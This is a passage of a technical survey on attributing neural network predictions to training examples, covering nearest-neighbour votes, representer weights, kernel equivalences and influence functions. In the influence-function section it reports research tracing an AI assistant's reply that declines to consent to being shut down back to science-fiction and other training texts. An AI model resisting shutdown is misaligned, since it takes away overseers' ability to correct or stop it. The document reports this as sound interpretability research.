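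Two models can be equally accurate and disagree on many individual cases. Two classifiers that are each right on 77 of 100 cases disagree on 46 of them if they make no mistakes in common. Schmaltz measured agreement directly in 2021, on 14,867 words from held-out essays. He also computed an F0.5 that treats the network's flags as the correct answers.

| Network | Agreement, one neighbour | Agreement, eight neighbours | F0.5 on the network's flags, eight neighbours |
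|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on sentence labels | 92.8% | 94.3% | 76.4 |
| Min-max training added | 95.8% | 96.5% | 76.9 |
| Trained on word labels | 96.5% | 97.0% | 75.9 |

The agreement rates overstate how well the vote imitates a network, because most words are not flagged. On the FCE test set, the first network's precision and recall imply that it flags about 12% of words, so an imitation that never flagged anything would agree with it on about 88%. The last column is more informative, and shows that the vote only roughly reproduces the network's behaviour on the words a user would ask about.

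Some of the disagreements are improvements. Measured against the true labels on the same held-out words, the first network had an F0.5 of 44.9 and its approximation 48.1. With min-max training, the scores were 49.6 and 52.9, and for the network trained on word labels they were almost equal. The approximation can score higher only if some of its predictions differ from the network's, so a higher score makes it more attractive as a classifier but also means it explains the network less exactly.

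### How much credit each neighbour gets

Schmaltz tried two other ways of setting the weights. One gave each of the eight neighbours a weight of 1/8. The other learned a fixed weight for each rank, so the nearest neighbour always got the same share regardless of its distance. For the network trained on sentence labels, both versions matched the network's predictions on 94.2% of words, compared with 94.3% for the distance-based weights.

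So the network's outputs do not determine how much credit each training example should get. In the two-neighbour case, equal weights would give contributions of 0.9 and −0.75 instead of about 1.3 and −0.4, and the vote would still be positive. Schmaltz prefers distance-based weights because they rank the neighbours and add only one parameter. He kept to eight neighbours because using 25 improved the match only marginally for some networks and gave users more examples to read.

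### Adding news sentences to the vote

Schmaltz repeated his test on the mixture of essays and news, replacing the single-match veto with the vote. He again added the 50,000 correct news sentences to the support set.

| Network | F0.5 of the network | Vote over essays | Vote over essays and news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on sentence labels | 23.76 | 26.26 | 40.32 |
| Min-max training added | 25.76 | 26.98 | 46.26 |
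| Trained on word labels | 40.35 | 40.99 | 52.64 |

With the news sentences added, the vote scored about four points higher than the veto for the min-max network and about four points lower for the network trained on sentence labels. As before, the test could not show whether the method would miss real errors in news text.

The updated vote no longer describes the original network, because it corrects many of the network's false flags and so gives different outputs on those words. Users therefore have to choose between a support set that keeps the vote close to the network and one that makes the vote more accurate.

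### Neighbours as a sign of reliability

Schmaltz and Rasooly summarise the neighbours with a count, *q*. Starting from the nearest, they count the neighbours that meet two conditions, and stop at the first that fails either one. The network must have given the neighbour the same class as the vote gives the new example, and that class must be the neighbour's true label. A sequence of pass, pass, fail, pass therefore gives *q* = 2. Computing *q* does not require the new example's true label.

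On the protein validation data, *q* separated reliable predictions from unreliable ones. The third row of the table follows from the other figures.

| Neighbours that passed | Share of amino acids | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0.57 |
| All 25 | 24% | 0.96 |
| Between 1 and 24 | 54% | about 0.75 |
| All cases together | 100% | 0.76 |

Accuracy also varied with distance to the nearest training example, but less among amino acids with the same *q*. It was 0.82 for amino acids closer than the median distance and 0.70 for the rest. Among amino acids with *q* = 25, it was 0.96 for the closer ones and 0.94 for the others.

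A drop in the share of cases in which all 25 neighbours pass can also show that the data have changed. With the same network and stored reviews, the share was 92% for film reviews and 35% for tweets. A user could notice this drop without any labelled tweets. The share was also low on tasks that were hard for the network, at 31% for grammar, 25% for TS115 and 16% for CASP12, so a low share does not by itself indicate unfamiliar data.

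The size of a network's score is a measure of its confidence. Schmaltz compared it with the size of the vote's score on the mixture of essays and news, using the min-max network and a support set of essays. The vote's score was the better guide to which flags were correct. Among the quarter of flags with the largest scores, 50.7% of the vote's were correct, compared with 43.1% of the network's.

Combining a cut-off on the size of the score with a limit on distance worked much better, but it excluded most of the data. Schmaltz set both cut-offs at the average values for held-out words on which the vote and the network agreed. For the network trained on word labels, the approximation's F0.5 rose from 42.5 to 86.9, but only 4,219 of the 92,597 words met the conditions. When he applied similar conditions to whole tweets, 576 of 4,750 remained, and accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.4%. A further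 limit on the number of usable words left one tweet, which was classified correctly. Rejecting nearly every tweet is better described as detecting that tweets are not film reviews than as classifying them.

Schmaltz and Rasooly used *q* and distance more formally, to decide when a model should give a single answer. They built on conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible classes and uses held-out data to choose cut-offs so that the set contains the right class in, say, 90% of cases. This guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the held-out ones. Even then it holds only on average, so sets with a single class can be wrong more than 10% of the time.

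The method chooses separate cut-offs for groups of cases with the same *q* and similar distances, then adds classes to any set whose estimated probability is below 90%. On CASP12, its single-class sets were right 93% of the time, against 86% for a version of RAPS, an existing conformal method. But it gave a single class for only 16% of amino acids, compared with 36% for RAPS. The accuracy gap was wider for words with real grammatical errors, where single-class sets were right 88% of the time with the new method and 34% with RAPS. However, the new method hardly ever gave a single class for these words.

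### Changing the softmax

A softmax assigns the same probabilities to the same logits, whether or not the network has seen anything similar in training. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, replaced it with a function that also depends on the neighbours, the SDM activation:

SDM(z)ᵢ = (2 + q)^(d · zᵢ) / Σ꜀ (2 + q)^(d · z꜀)

The zᵢ are the logits, which supply the magnitude. Similarity is *q*, now without the limit of 25 and based on the network's own prediction instead of the vote's. The distance term, *d*, is the share of held-out examples that were farther from their nearest training match than the new example is from its own. Schmaltz calculates this share separately for each class and takes the smallest. If the new example is farther from its match than every held-out example was, *d* is 0.

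With logits of 1 and 0, the function gives these probabilities for the first class:

| Neighbours that passed (*q*) | *d* | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| 98 | 1 | 100/101 ≈ 0.99 |
| 98 | 0.5 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 |
| Any number | 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The ordinary softmax, which is the case *d* = 1 and *q* = e − 2 ≈ 0.72, gives 0.73. Since (2 + *q*)^(*dz*) equals e^(*z* · *d* · ln(2 + *q*)), the new function multiplies every logit by *d* · ln(2 + *q*) before applying softmax. This changes the model's confidence but not which class comes first, except that all classes tie when *d* is 0.

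Unlike the weighted vote, the SDM activation does not decompose a prediction over training examples, because the neighbours affect the result through a count and a distance, and no term in the formula belongs to any one of them. Schmaltz drops the vote because it needs separate training and extra parameters. He trains a small final layer with the SDM activation, recomputing *q* and *d* after each pass through the data, and keeps the version with the highest typical *q* on held-out data. Choosing the layer by its *q* may make *q* more useful, but it also makes *q* a less independent check on the network.

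The output is not yet a trustworthy probability, so Schmaltz adds steps that lower it when few comparable held-out examples exist. He wants predictions with a reported probability of at least 95% to be right at least 95% of the time for every predicted class and every true class. He points out that a method that rejects every case also meets this standard, so a fair comparison has to count how many cases each method accepts.

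He tested the approach on language models and reports that existing ways of estimating uncertainty did not reliably meet the standard, even when the data changed only modestly, while his own estimates were robust. He also used it to find labelling errors in MMLU-Pro, a carefully curated set of multiple-choice questions for testing language models. People can check the suspect questions by hand, which makes this a useful kind of test. In the same paper, he builds the function into the training of a language model. The result, which he calls an SDM network, is meant to verify whether its own output follows the instructions. He proposes that such a model could also estimate whether another model's answer is right, given the input and that answer.

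Most of the evidence for the vote, *q* and SDM comes from Schmaltz and his company, Reexpress AI. He was at Harvard when he published the 2021 article, and both later papers carry the company's name. The code for the 2021 experiments and the SDM software are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests. Results from groups with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence than further results from the company.

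### Where an imitation can fail

A simplified model can match a network on familiar data but not on new data. Friedman and colleagues showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using transformers trained either to complete computer code or to balance brackets, a task in which each closing bracket has to match the right opening one. They simplified the trained networks' internal vectors, either by reducing the number of dimensions or by clustering similar vectors, and compared the simplified networks' predictions with the originals'.

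The simplified network consistently matched the original more closely on inputs like the training data than on inputs designed to differ from it, such as more deeply nested brackets. In some cases the original handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified network failed, while in others the simplified network did better. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have wrongly predicted the original's behavior on these inputs.

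This result does not directly apply to the vote, which keeps the network intact up to its last layer. But the 2021 agreement rates could not have revealed such a problem, because the words came from the same kind of essays as the training data. On the mixture of essays and news, the min-max network flagged 7,327 words, and the vote over essays flagged 5,837. The vote therefore left at least 1,490 of the network's flagged words unflagged, or about a fifth, and may have flagged some that the network did not.

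Schmaltz treats disagreement between the vote and the network as useful information, because an approximation tends to diverge from the network on inputs where the network is unreliable. The 2021 results support this for essays, where agreement and accuracy both rose with the size of the vote's score. A user who runs both can send disagreements to a person for review. If the network was right, as it was in some of the bracket experiments, that person will have checked its prediction unnecessarily.

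Disagreement between the network and the vote gives no warning when both make the same mistake. This happened with the news sentences, where a false flag often matched another false flag in the database. Distance from the training data is not always a reliable warning either. Schmaltz and Rasooly divided the tweets into two bands by distance from the training reviews, and the vote was right on 72% of the nearer tweets and 83% of the farther ones. For positive tweets, the figures were 54% and 84%. For film reviews, the vote was more accurate in the nearer band, at 95% compared with 91% in the farther one. So a tweet can be close to the training reviews and still be a likely error. Disagreement and distance are useful warnings only where someone has checked them on similar data.

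### Models that consult stored examples

Some models use stored examples to make their predictions. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds the training examples nearest to a new input at every layer of a trained network. For each possible label, it counts the neighbours that have a different label, then compares this count with the counts for held-out examples and their true labels. If 12 of 15 neighbours across the layers have the label "cat", the count for "cat" is 3. If 40% of the held-out examples had a count of 3 or more for their true label, "cat" gets a credibility of 0.4. The model predicts the label with the highest credibility. If that credibility is low, it suggests that the training data offer little support for any label.

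In *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) applied this method to text, using the comparison with training examples to attribute a prediction to individual words. They scored each word by how much removing it changed the neighbours' support for the prediction, because they considered the network's confidence too unreliable a measure of the word's effect.

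The language model kNN-LM, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in *Generalization through Memorization* (2020), stores a representation of each context in a text collection along with the word that came next. To predict a word, it finds the nearest stored contexts and lets their next words vote, with more weight for closer ones. It then mixes the result with the network's own prediction:

p(word) = λ · p_neighbours(word) + (1 − λ) · p_network(word)

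If the neighbours' weight λ is 0.25, and the neighbours give a word a probability of 0.8 while the network gives it 0.2, the combined probability is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. The neighbours' share, 0.20, divides exactly among the stored contexts that were followed by that word. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, the method lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.9 points to 15.79 without further training. Khandelwal and colleagues could also adapt the model to a new kind of text by changing the stored contexts.

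In both systems, the neighbours are part of the computation that produces the output. Deleting a stored context from kNN-LM can change its prediction without retraining. Deleting an example from Schmaltz's support set changes the vote but not the original network's output, because the network doesn't use the support set. The vote's terms are therefore an interpretation of the network, and they are only approximate, whereas the representer weights in the next section split a last-layer logit exactly over the training examples.

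This difference disappears if people use the vote in place of the network's own prediction, as Schmaltz and Rasooly do. The vote's terms then sum exactly to the score, and a user can see which stored examples would have to change for the answer to change. The exemplar vectors are still just as hard to explain, because the network computes them with parameters learned from the same training examples. Deleting an example from the support set removes its vote but not its effect on those parameters.

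## Exact weights on training examples in the last layer

A nearest-neighbour vote only approximates the network's logit, and its weights have to be fitted. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) showed that if the last layer was trained in a particular way, the logit is exactly a weighted sum over all the training examples, with weights that follow from the training objective.

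### From a zero gradient to a sum

Let f be the representation that enters the last layer and w the layer's weights for one class, so that the logit is the inner product w · f. Suppose training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ L(w · fᵢ, yᵢ) + λ‖w‖²

The loss L measures how badly the logit of training example *i* fits its label yᵢ. The second term, an L2 penalty, is λ times the sum of the squared weights and keeps them small. At a stationary point, where training can settle, the gradient with respect to w is zero:

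(1/n) Σᵢ L′ᵢ fᵢ + 2λw = 0

Here L′ᵢ is the slope of the loss as example *i*'s logit changes. Solving for w gives

w = Σᵢ αᵢ fᵢ, with αᵢ = −L′ᵢ / (2λn)

The layer's weights are therefore a weighted sum of the training representations. The logit of a new input with representation f is

w · f = Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ · f)

Each term multiplies a weight αᵢ, which is the same for every new input, by the similarity between two representations. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) derives this general form, a global importance times a local similarity, from a set of axioms. Influence estimates, covered in the next section, also take this form.

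The weight is proportional to the slope of the loss, so examples that the model fits perfectly have zero weight. With several classes, each example has a separate weight for each class. Suppose the model gives a training photo of a zebra probabilities of 0.9 for "zebra" and 0.1 for "horse". Under the usual classification loss, the photo's weights for those classes are proportional to 0.1 and −0.1, so it raises the "zebra" logit and lowers the "horse" logit for a new image with a similar representation. Yeh and colleagues call such positive and negative terms excitatory and inhibitory.

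### A share of the sum and the effect of removal

Suppose the representation is a single number, 1 for the first training example and 2 for the second. Both targets are 1, the loss is half the squared error and the penalty is 0.25w². Training minimises

½ [½(w − 1)² + ½(2w − 1)²] + 0.25w²

The slope is 3w − 1.5, which is zero at w = 0.5. Since 2λn = 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 1, each α is the target minus the prediction, so α is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the first example and 1 − 1 = 0 for the second. A test point with representation 4 scores 0.5 × 4 = 2. The first example contributes 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2 and the second contributes nothing.

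If we drop the first example's loss term and leave everything else unchanged, including the division by two, the slope becomes 2.5w − 1, so w falls to 0.4 and the score to 1.6. Removing the first example lowers the score by only 0.4, even though that example had contributed the whole sum, because the second example now contributes 0.2 × 2 × 4 = 1.6. The second example's weight rises from 0 to 0.2 because the model no longer fits it exactly.

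A weight of zero is easier to interpret. Removing the second example's loss term leaves w at 0.5, because the gradient of that term is zero there. This too holds only while the representations stay fixed, and full retraining would change them.

### Explaining a network that has already been trained

Many networks are trained without such a penalty, or their training stops before reaching a stationary point. Yeh and colleagues therefore refit the last layer with the penalty, using the original network's probabilities as targets instead of the true labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, refitting took less than a minute, and the new layer's probabilities had a correlation of almost 1 with the original network's.

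The sum is exact for the refitted layer, but it describes the original layer only as closely as the two agree. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) instead replaces the last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier in which only examples at or inside the margin around the class boundary get non-zero weights. Users then have fewer examples to read, but the list is shorter because of the choice of refit.

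### Finding bad labels and explaining errors

Yeh and colleagues first tested whether the weights could be used to find bad labels. They flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse images, which reduced the accuracy of a logistic regression (in effect, a last layer on its own) to 0.55. A simulated user then checked the images with the largest weights first, corrected any wrong labels and retrained the model. This method found as many bad labels as influence functions and gave higher test accuracy, and both methods beat checking at random. But in a logistic regression, the size of an example's weight for its own label depends only on how badly the model fits that label. Sorting by training loss would give the same order, so the test provides little evidence about the similarity part of the formula.

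One network, trained on photographs of animals, misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the strongest inhibitory examples included the same four training images, which showed antelopes alongside other animals and had labels such as "zebra" or "elephant". Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned from these labels to suppress "antelope" when a small antelope appeared with a larger object.

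That account is plausible and a useful lead for cleaning the data, but it is less clear that these four images caused the errors. An example's weight for "antelope" is the same for every test image, so an image with a large negative weight will tend to recur in the explanations of similar photographs. Correcting the four labels and retraining would test this directly.

After a refit of about 7 seconds on CIFAR-10, the method computed the terms for one test image in 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. In over 30% of the test cases, the influence values were exactly zero for every training image, whereas the representer terms were not.

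The logit is a sum over training examples, so its gradient with respect to the test image's pixels is also a sum over training examples. Yeh and colleagues used this to split an attribution map into one map per training example. For a test image of a zebra, a training photo that clearly showed the animal's face produced a map concentrated on the face, while less clear photos produced maps with more of the background. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) instead splits each training example's contribution among that example's own features. In its toy case, only one training example contains information about the second of two features. The ordinary decomposition gives that example all the credit, and the finer decomposition shows that only the example's second feature matters.

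### What the last layer leaves out

The formula takes the representations fᵢ and f as given, so it has no term for how training examples shaped them. Suppose an early layer learned to detect stripes from one group of zebra photos. That layer now affects the similarity between every pair of striped animals, but the formula assigns the resulting credit to whichever examples have large weights in the last layer.

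Researchers disagree about which layer to use for the related influence scores. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that scores from the last layer of a language model may cancel out because different examples share features there. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) replies that cancellation is an unreliable guide, and proves that including parameters with high cancellation can improve the estimates.

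### Following the whole network through training

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, tried to include every layer by following the parameters through training. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and each training example contributes part of each move. If the steps are infinitely small, adding up their effects on the output y for an input x gives

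y(x) = y₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ · [∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)] dt

where y₀ is the untrained network's output and ∇y is the gradient of the output with respect to all the parameters. An example contributes strongly if the model fitted it badly for much of training and if the parameter changes that altered its output also altered the output for x.

Domingos then rewrote this as a kernel machine, a model that computes b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where the kernel K measures the similarity of two inputs. His path kernel is the integral of the gradient product alone, and aᵢ is an average of −L′ᵢ. He argued that this result makes deep networks much easier to interpret and casts doubt on the common view that they discover new representations.

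In an ordinary kernel machine, the weights aᵢ and the constant b are fixed numbers. In Domingos's version both depend on x, as he acknowledged, because the average gives more weight to the times when the gradients for x and xᵢ were similar. This weakens the comparison considerably, because almost any function can be written in the same form if the weights can change with every input. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call this dependence "difficult to interpret" and prefer to leave the integral as it is. They note that only the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine. The formula also does not show that representations are unimportant, since the gradients in the kernel change as the network learns.

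The contributions can also depend on how long training continues after the model has stopped changing. If we remove the penalty from the one-parameter example and start from w = 0, the weight approaches 0.6 and the test score approaches 2.4. At that point, the first example still pushes w up and the second pushes it down by an equal amount. Each further unit of training time adds 0.8 to the first example's contribution and subtracts 0.8 from the second's, so the total stays at 2.4 while the two contributions grow without limit in opposite directions.

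### Exact versions for real training steps

Real training uses finite steps, so the integral is only approximate. Courtois and colleagues derived a version for finite steps with an error that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) keeps infinitely small steps but obtains fixed weights, provided the sign of each example's loss slope never changes during training. The second example above breaks this condition because the model first undershoots its target and later overshoots it.

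In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) remove the error that finite training steps introduce. Within each step, they average the test input's gradient along the straight line between the old and new parameters, and hold the training gradients fixed at the values that determined the step. The sum is exact for the same reason that integrated gradients are complete, except that the line runs through parameter space instead of input space.

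Their version becomes a single kernel machine with a constant b and fixed weights only if two conditions hold. The untrained network must give the same output for every input, which they arrange by setting its last-layer weights to zero. The slope of the loss must also stay constant. This holds for the usual classification loss if the output is the log probability, because the loss is then minus the output for the correct class. But using this output also gives every training example the same weight for its own class, so all the differences between examples' contributions come from the kernel.

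On a small artificial dataset, the kernel machine reproduced the network's outputs to the limits of computer arithmetic. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a close match required 200 points along the line for every training step. Using a single point, as earlier versions did, gave a visibly poor match. The method also requires the network's parameters and a gradient for every training example at each step. With 1,000 steps and 10,000 examples, that is 10 million gradients, each with as many numbers as the network has parameters.

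The resulting contributions were hard to interpret because they did not follow the ordinary distance between inputs. Bell and colleagues concluded that most of them reflected an overall change in the network's internal representation. They also noted that the kernel might not be unique, since changing the parameters one at a time within each step, instead of all together, gives another valid kernel machine with the same outputs. *Novel Kernel Models and Exact Representor Theory for Neural Networks* (2024) gives another exact theory, whose formulas include terms for combinations of training examples as well as for single examples.

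### Do networks preserve case structure?

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, return to the last layer with a different split. They start from case-based decision theory, in which a person scores each possible action by adding up its returns in past cases, giving more weight to more relevant cases. They freeze a trained network's last hidden layer and fit a linear model to each action's returns in the training cases, with an L2 penalty of strength λ. The fitted score for an action is then

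Σᵢ cᵢ(x) · rᵢ, with cᵢ(x) = fᵢᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ f

where rᵢ is the action's return in case *i*, G is the sum of fᵢfᵢᵀ over the training cases and I is the identity matrix. The coefficients cᵢ(x) are the same for every action.

The one-parameter example shows how this differs from the representer formula. Multiplying its objective by four gives the sum of the squared errors plus w², so λ = 1 and G = 1² + 2² = 5. The coefficients for the test point are 1 × 4/6 ≈ 0.67 and 2 × 4/6 ≈ 1.33, and both returns are 1.

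| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Representer terms | 2 | 0 |
| Case contributions | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Fall in score when its loss term is dropped | 0.4 | 0 |

The first two rows each sum to 2, the score for the same prediction by the same model. The case contributions measure how the score would change if a target were changed and the model refitted. For example, if the second target were 0 instead of 1, refitting would lower the score by 1.33. The representer terms depend on how far the model's output for each example is from its target at the end of training.

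Yan and colleagues tested small networks on an artificial task and on three tasks with real inputs: electricity bidding, credit approval and credit limits. They constructed the returns for every action themselves. The linear model learns from these returns and not from the network's outputs, so it could disagree with the network. They proved that both must choose the same action if the gap between the fitted model's top two scores is more than twice its largest error in reproducing the network's scores.

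| Task | Same action as the network | Agreement guaranteed by the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bidding | 99.2% | 95.5% |
| Credit approval | 98.3% | 91.9% |
| Credit limits | 95.3% | 79.9% |

On the artificial task, the fitted scores matched the network's almost perfectly (R² = 0.9998, where 1 is a perfect match). With an untrained network's representations, R² was −0.67, which is worse than always predicting the average. So the trained layer contains the information needed to predict the returns. But the formula can split the score over training cases for any representation, trained or not, so being able to split it is not evidence of what the network learned.

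The case-based interpretation has the stricter requirement that no coefficient be negative, because a past case cannot have negative relevance. None of the 250 bidding inputs that Yan and colleagues examined met this requirement, and neither did any input in the artificial task. On average, 44% of the coefficients for the bidding inputs were negative. Yan and colleagues still conclude that networks can preserve a recoverable case structure, but by their own requirement, these results support describing a prediction as a signed sum, not as a decision based on relevant cases.

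They also compared the contributions with a reference that multiplied each case's similarity to the input by its difference in returns between two actions. The contributions had a correlation of 0.60 with this reference, while scores modelled on representer points and influence functions had a correlation of roughly zero. The comparison favours their method because the reference has the same form as their contributions, whereas the other scores use the fitted model's errors.

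The cases with the largest coefficients were less stable than the scores. A quarter of the way through training, a model fitted to the network's representations already matched the network's scores with an R² of 0.98, but the overlap between its top 30 cases and the final top 30 was only 0.54, where 1 means identical sets.

A short list of cases can also misrepresent the sum. For one bidding decision, Yan and colleagues display three supporting and three opposing cases, whose contributions add up to −0.70. The full margin was 7.99 in favour of the chosen bid, so the other 13,426 training cases contributed 8.70. On the artificial task, they removed the ten strongest supporting cases out of 500 and refitted the linear model. The margin fell by a normalised 0.0019 (95% interval −0.0044 to 0.0082), which was not clearly more than when they removed ten cases at random.

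## Influence functions and the effect of removing training data

When Yan and colleagues removed ten cases, they only had to refit a linear model. To find how one example affects a whole network, researchers would have to retrain the network without it, which takes too much computation to do for every example in a large dataset. Influence functions instead use the trained network to estimate how an output would change if a training example counted for slightly less.

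### From a small change in weight to an estimate

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to neural networks. Let J(θ) be the average training loss for parameters θ, and suppose that training has found its minimum. If one example z gets an extra weight ε, training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The gradient is zero at the new minimum:

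∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

As ε moves away from zero, θ has to shift to keep this equation true. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. By the chain rule, the influence of z on an output f, such as a logit, is

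−∇f(θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Each of the n training examples has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting ε = −1/n. The estimated change in f is therefore the influence times −1/n.

Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as the resistance of the other training examples. An example moves the parameters a long way if it pushes them in a direction that hardly affects the loss on the rest of the data. As a result, in a model that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, some training sevens lowered the model's confidence that a test image was a seven. A comparison of pixels alone would have counted every training seven as helpful.

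In the one-parameter example from the previous section, the Hessian is 3, and the first-order estimate is that dropping the first example's loss term lowers the score by 0.33. The score actually falls by 0.40, because dropping the term also lowers the Hessian to 2.5, which the estimate does not account for.

An influence is the rate at which the output changes as an example's weight changes, so the influences need not add up to the score. Koh and Liang count any penalty on the parameters as part of each example's loss, so the gradients of all the examples sum to zero at an exact minimum. The influences are those gradients multiplied by the same quantities, so they also sum to zero there, whatever the score is.

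Koh and Liang checked the estimates by retraining. They took a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits, chose a misclassified test image, and removed, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. Logistic regression is a favourable case, since its training loss has a single minimum. When they repeated the check on a convolutional network, they continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting again, so they measured only a local change.

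### Scaling the estimate to 52 billion parameters

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never computed it in full. For each output, they approximated the product of the inverse Hessian and the output's gradient through a series of quick steps. A large network can need thousands of these steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Before 2023, the largest networks anyone had analysed in this way had 300 million parameters.

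Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, raised the model size to 52 billion parameters with an approximation called EK-FAC. In a layer of weights, the gradient for one weight is the product of an incoming activation and a gradient from the output side. The curvature linking two weights is the average, over the data, of the product of their gradients. EK-FAC treats the activations and the output-side gradients as independent, which splits this average into two simpler ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of 10¹² entries with two matrices of 10⁶ entries each. The method then corrects the amount of curvature in each direction to match the data. It ignores curvature between layers, and Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the feed-forward layers, holding attention fixed.

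They also had to compute a gradient for every training text they wanted to score. Doing this for all the training data would take as much computation as the original training, and would have to be repeated for every output they wanted to explain. At first they reduced the work by scoring only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the output. This filter discards texts that are related to the output in meaning but not in wording, so for most of the study they instead compressed the gradients of dozens of outputs, held them in memory together, and compared each training text with all of them in one pass. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was only a fraction of the training data.

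### Abstraction and word order

One example was a reply in which an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the training texts that most influenced this reply only shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer asks its crew to stay, and the next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. The pattern was similar for a word problem about selling hair clips, where the small model's list included a legal dispute over the clips on an elevator cable and the large model's list included worked mathematics.

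Language also mattered less in larger models. English texts had almost no influence on the probability that the small model assigned to Korean and Turkish translations of the shutdown reply, but their influence grew with model size.

Grosse and colleagues found little sign that the models were copying training text. No single text dominated the influence on an output, except for famous quotations, which they included as a check. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the output. Averaged over many outputs, influence was spread evenly through the layers, and the most abstract connections were in the middle layers. This spread is a problem for methods such as representer weights, which use only the last layer.

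Many high-scoring texts looked irrelevant, with nearly all their influence on a few tokens. Grosse and colleagues didn't know whether these were errors or real effects and usually skipped them, so the examples they present are tidier than the full lists. The assistant's replies also came from a larger model that had been fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of examples), whereas the influence scores are for smaller models that had not been fine-tuned. The scores therefore suggest where such a reply could come from, but they can't show why the assistant gave it.

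Grosse and colleagues tested the effect of word order using invented facts. For the completion "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", they wrote possible training sentences and measured their influence. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the name came last. If the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and deleting the words about the presidency then made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Word order had the same effect in translation. For an English-to-Mandarin translation, one training text had an influence of 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first. The Mandarin alone had an influence of 0.020.

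They warned that real training might overcome this limit in ways that a local estimate would miss, but it seems not to, at least in fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned language models on invented facts stated in one order and found that the models could not answer questions that required the other order. This is one of the clearer cases in which actual training confirmed what an influence estimate had suggested.

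The evidence on abstraction is more limited. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on increasing amounts of text and found that some grammatical constructions drew more support from related constructions as the models grew, while others did not. They also cite work by Kowal and colleagues (2026) that complicates the thematic matches. That work found that the usual influence score tends to pick out texts tied to generic concepts in an output rather than to the specific trait a researcher is asking about, so a story about a lonely computer might rank highly because it is about a computer.

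### Which documents influence answers to reasoning questions

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024; ICLR 2025) used the same method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* to test whether language models solve simple mathematics problems by retrieving answers seen in training. Their study is the most detailed use of influence functions as evidence about how models reason.

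Ruis and colleagues studied two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model they wrote 40 factual questions, half of which it answered correctly, and 40 reasoning questions of types it could solve at least 80% of the time. For the reasoning questions, both models calculated the slope of a line between two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. They then scored 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, sampled from across pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on general text).

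The score estimates how much a document raises the log-probability of the model's whole answer, including its reasoning steps. Long or unlikely answers have more log-probability to gain, so Ruis and colleagues divided the score by the answer's information content in nats. An answer with probability e⁻²⁰ contains 20 nats, so a document that raises its log-probability by 0.1 scores 0.005 per nat.

Ruis and colleagues' main finding comes from correlating the 5 million document scores for each pair of questions. Scores for questions of the same reasoning type were positively correlated in three of the four combinations of model and task, most strongly for slopes in the larger model. Scores for most pairs of factual questions were not. So a document that helps with one slope problem tends to help with another that has different numbers, whereas each fact depends mostly on its own documents. With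 5 million documents, even a correlation of 0.0025 would reach the significance level they emphasise (p below 4 × 10⁻⁸), so their control experiment is better evidence. In it, questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning mostly did not show the correlation. Some of the overlap still seems to come from the way the working was formatted.

They also searched the most influential documents for answers and for methods.

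| Found among the top-ranked documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
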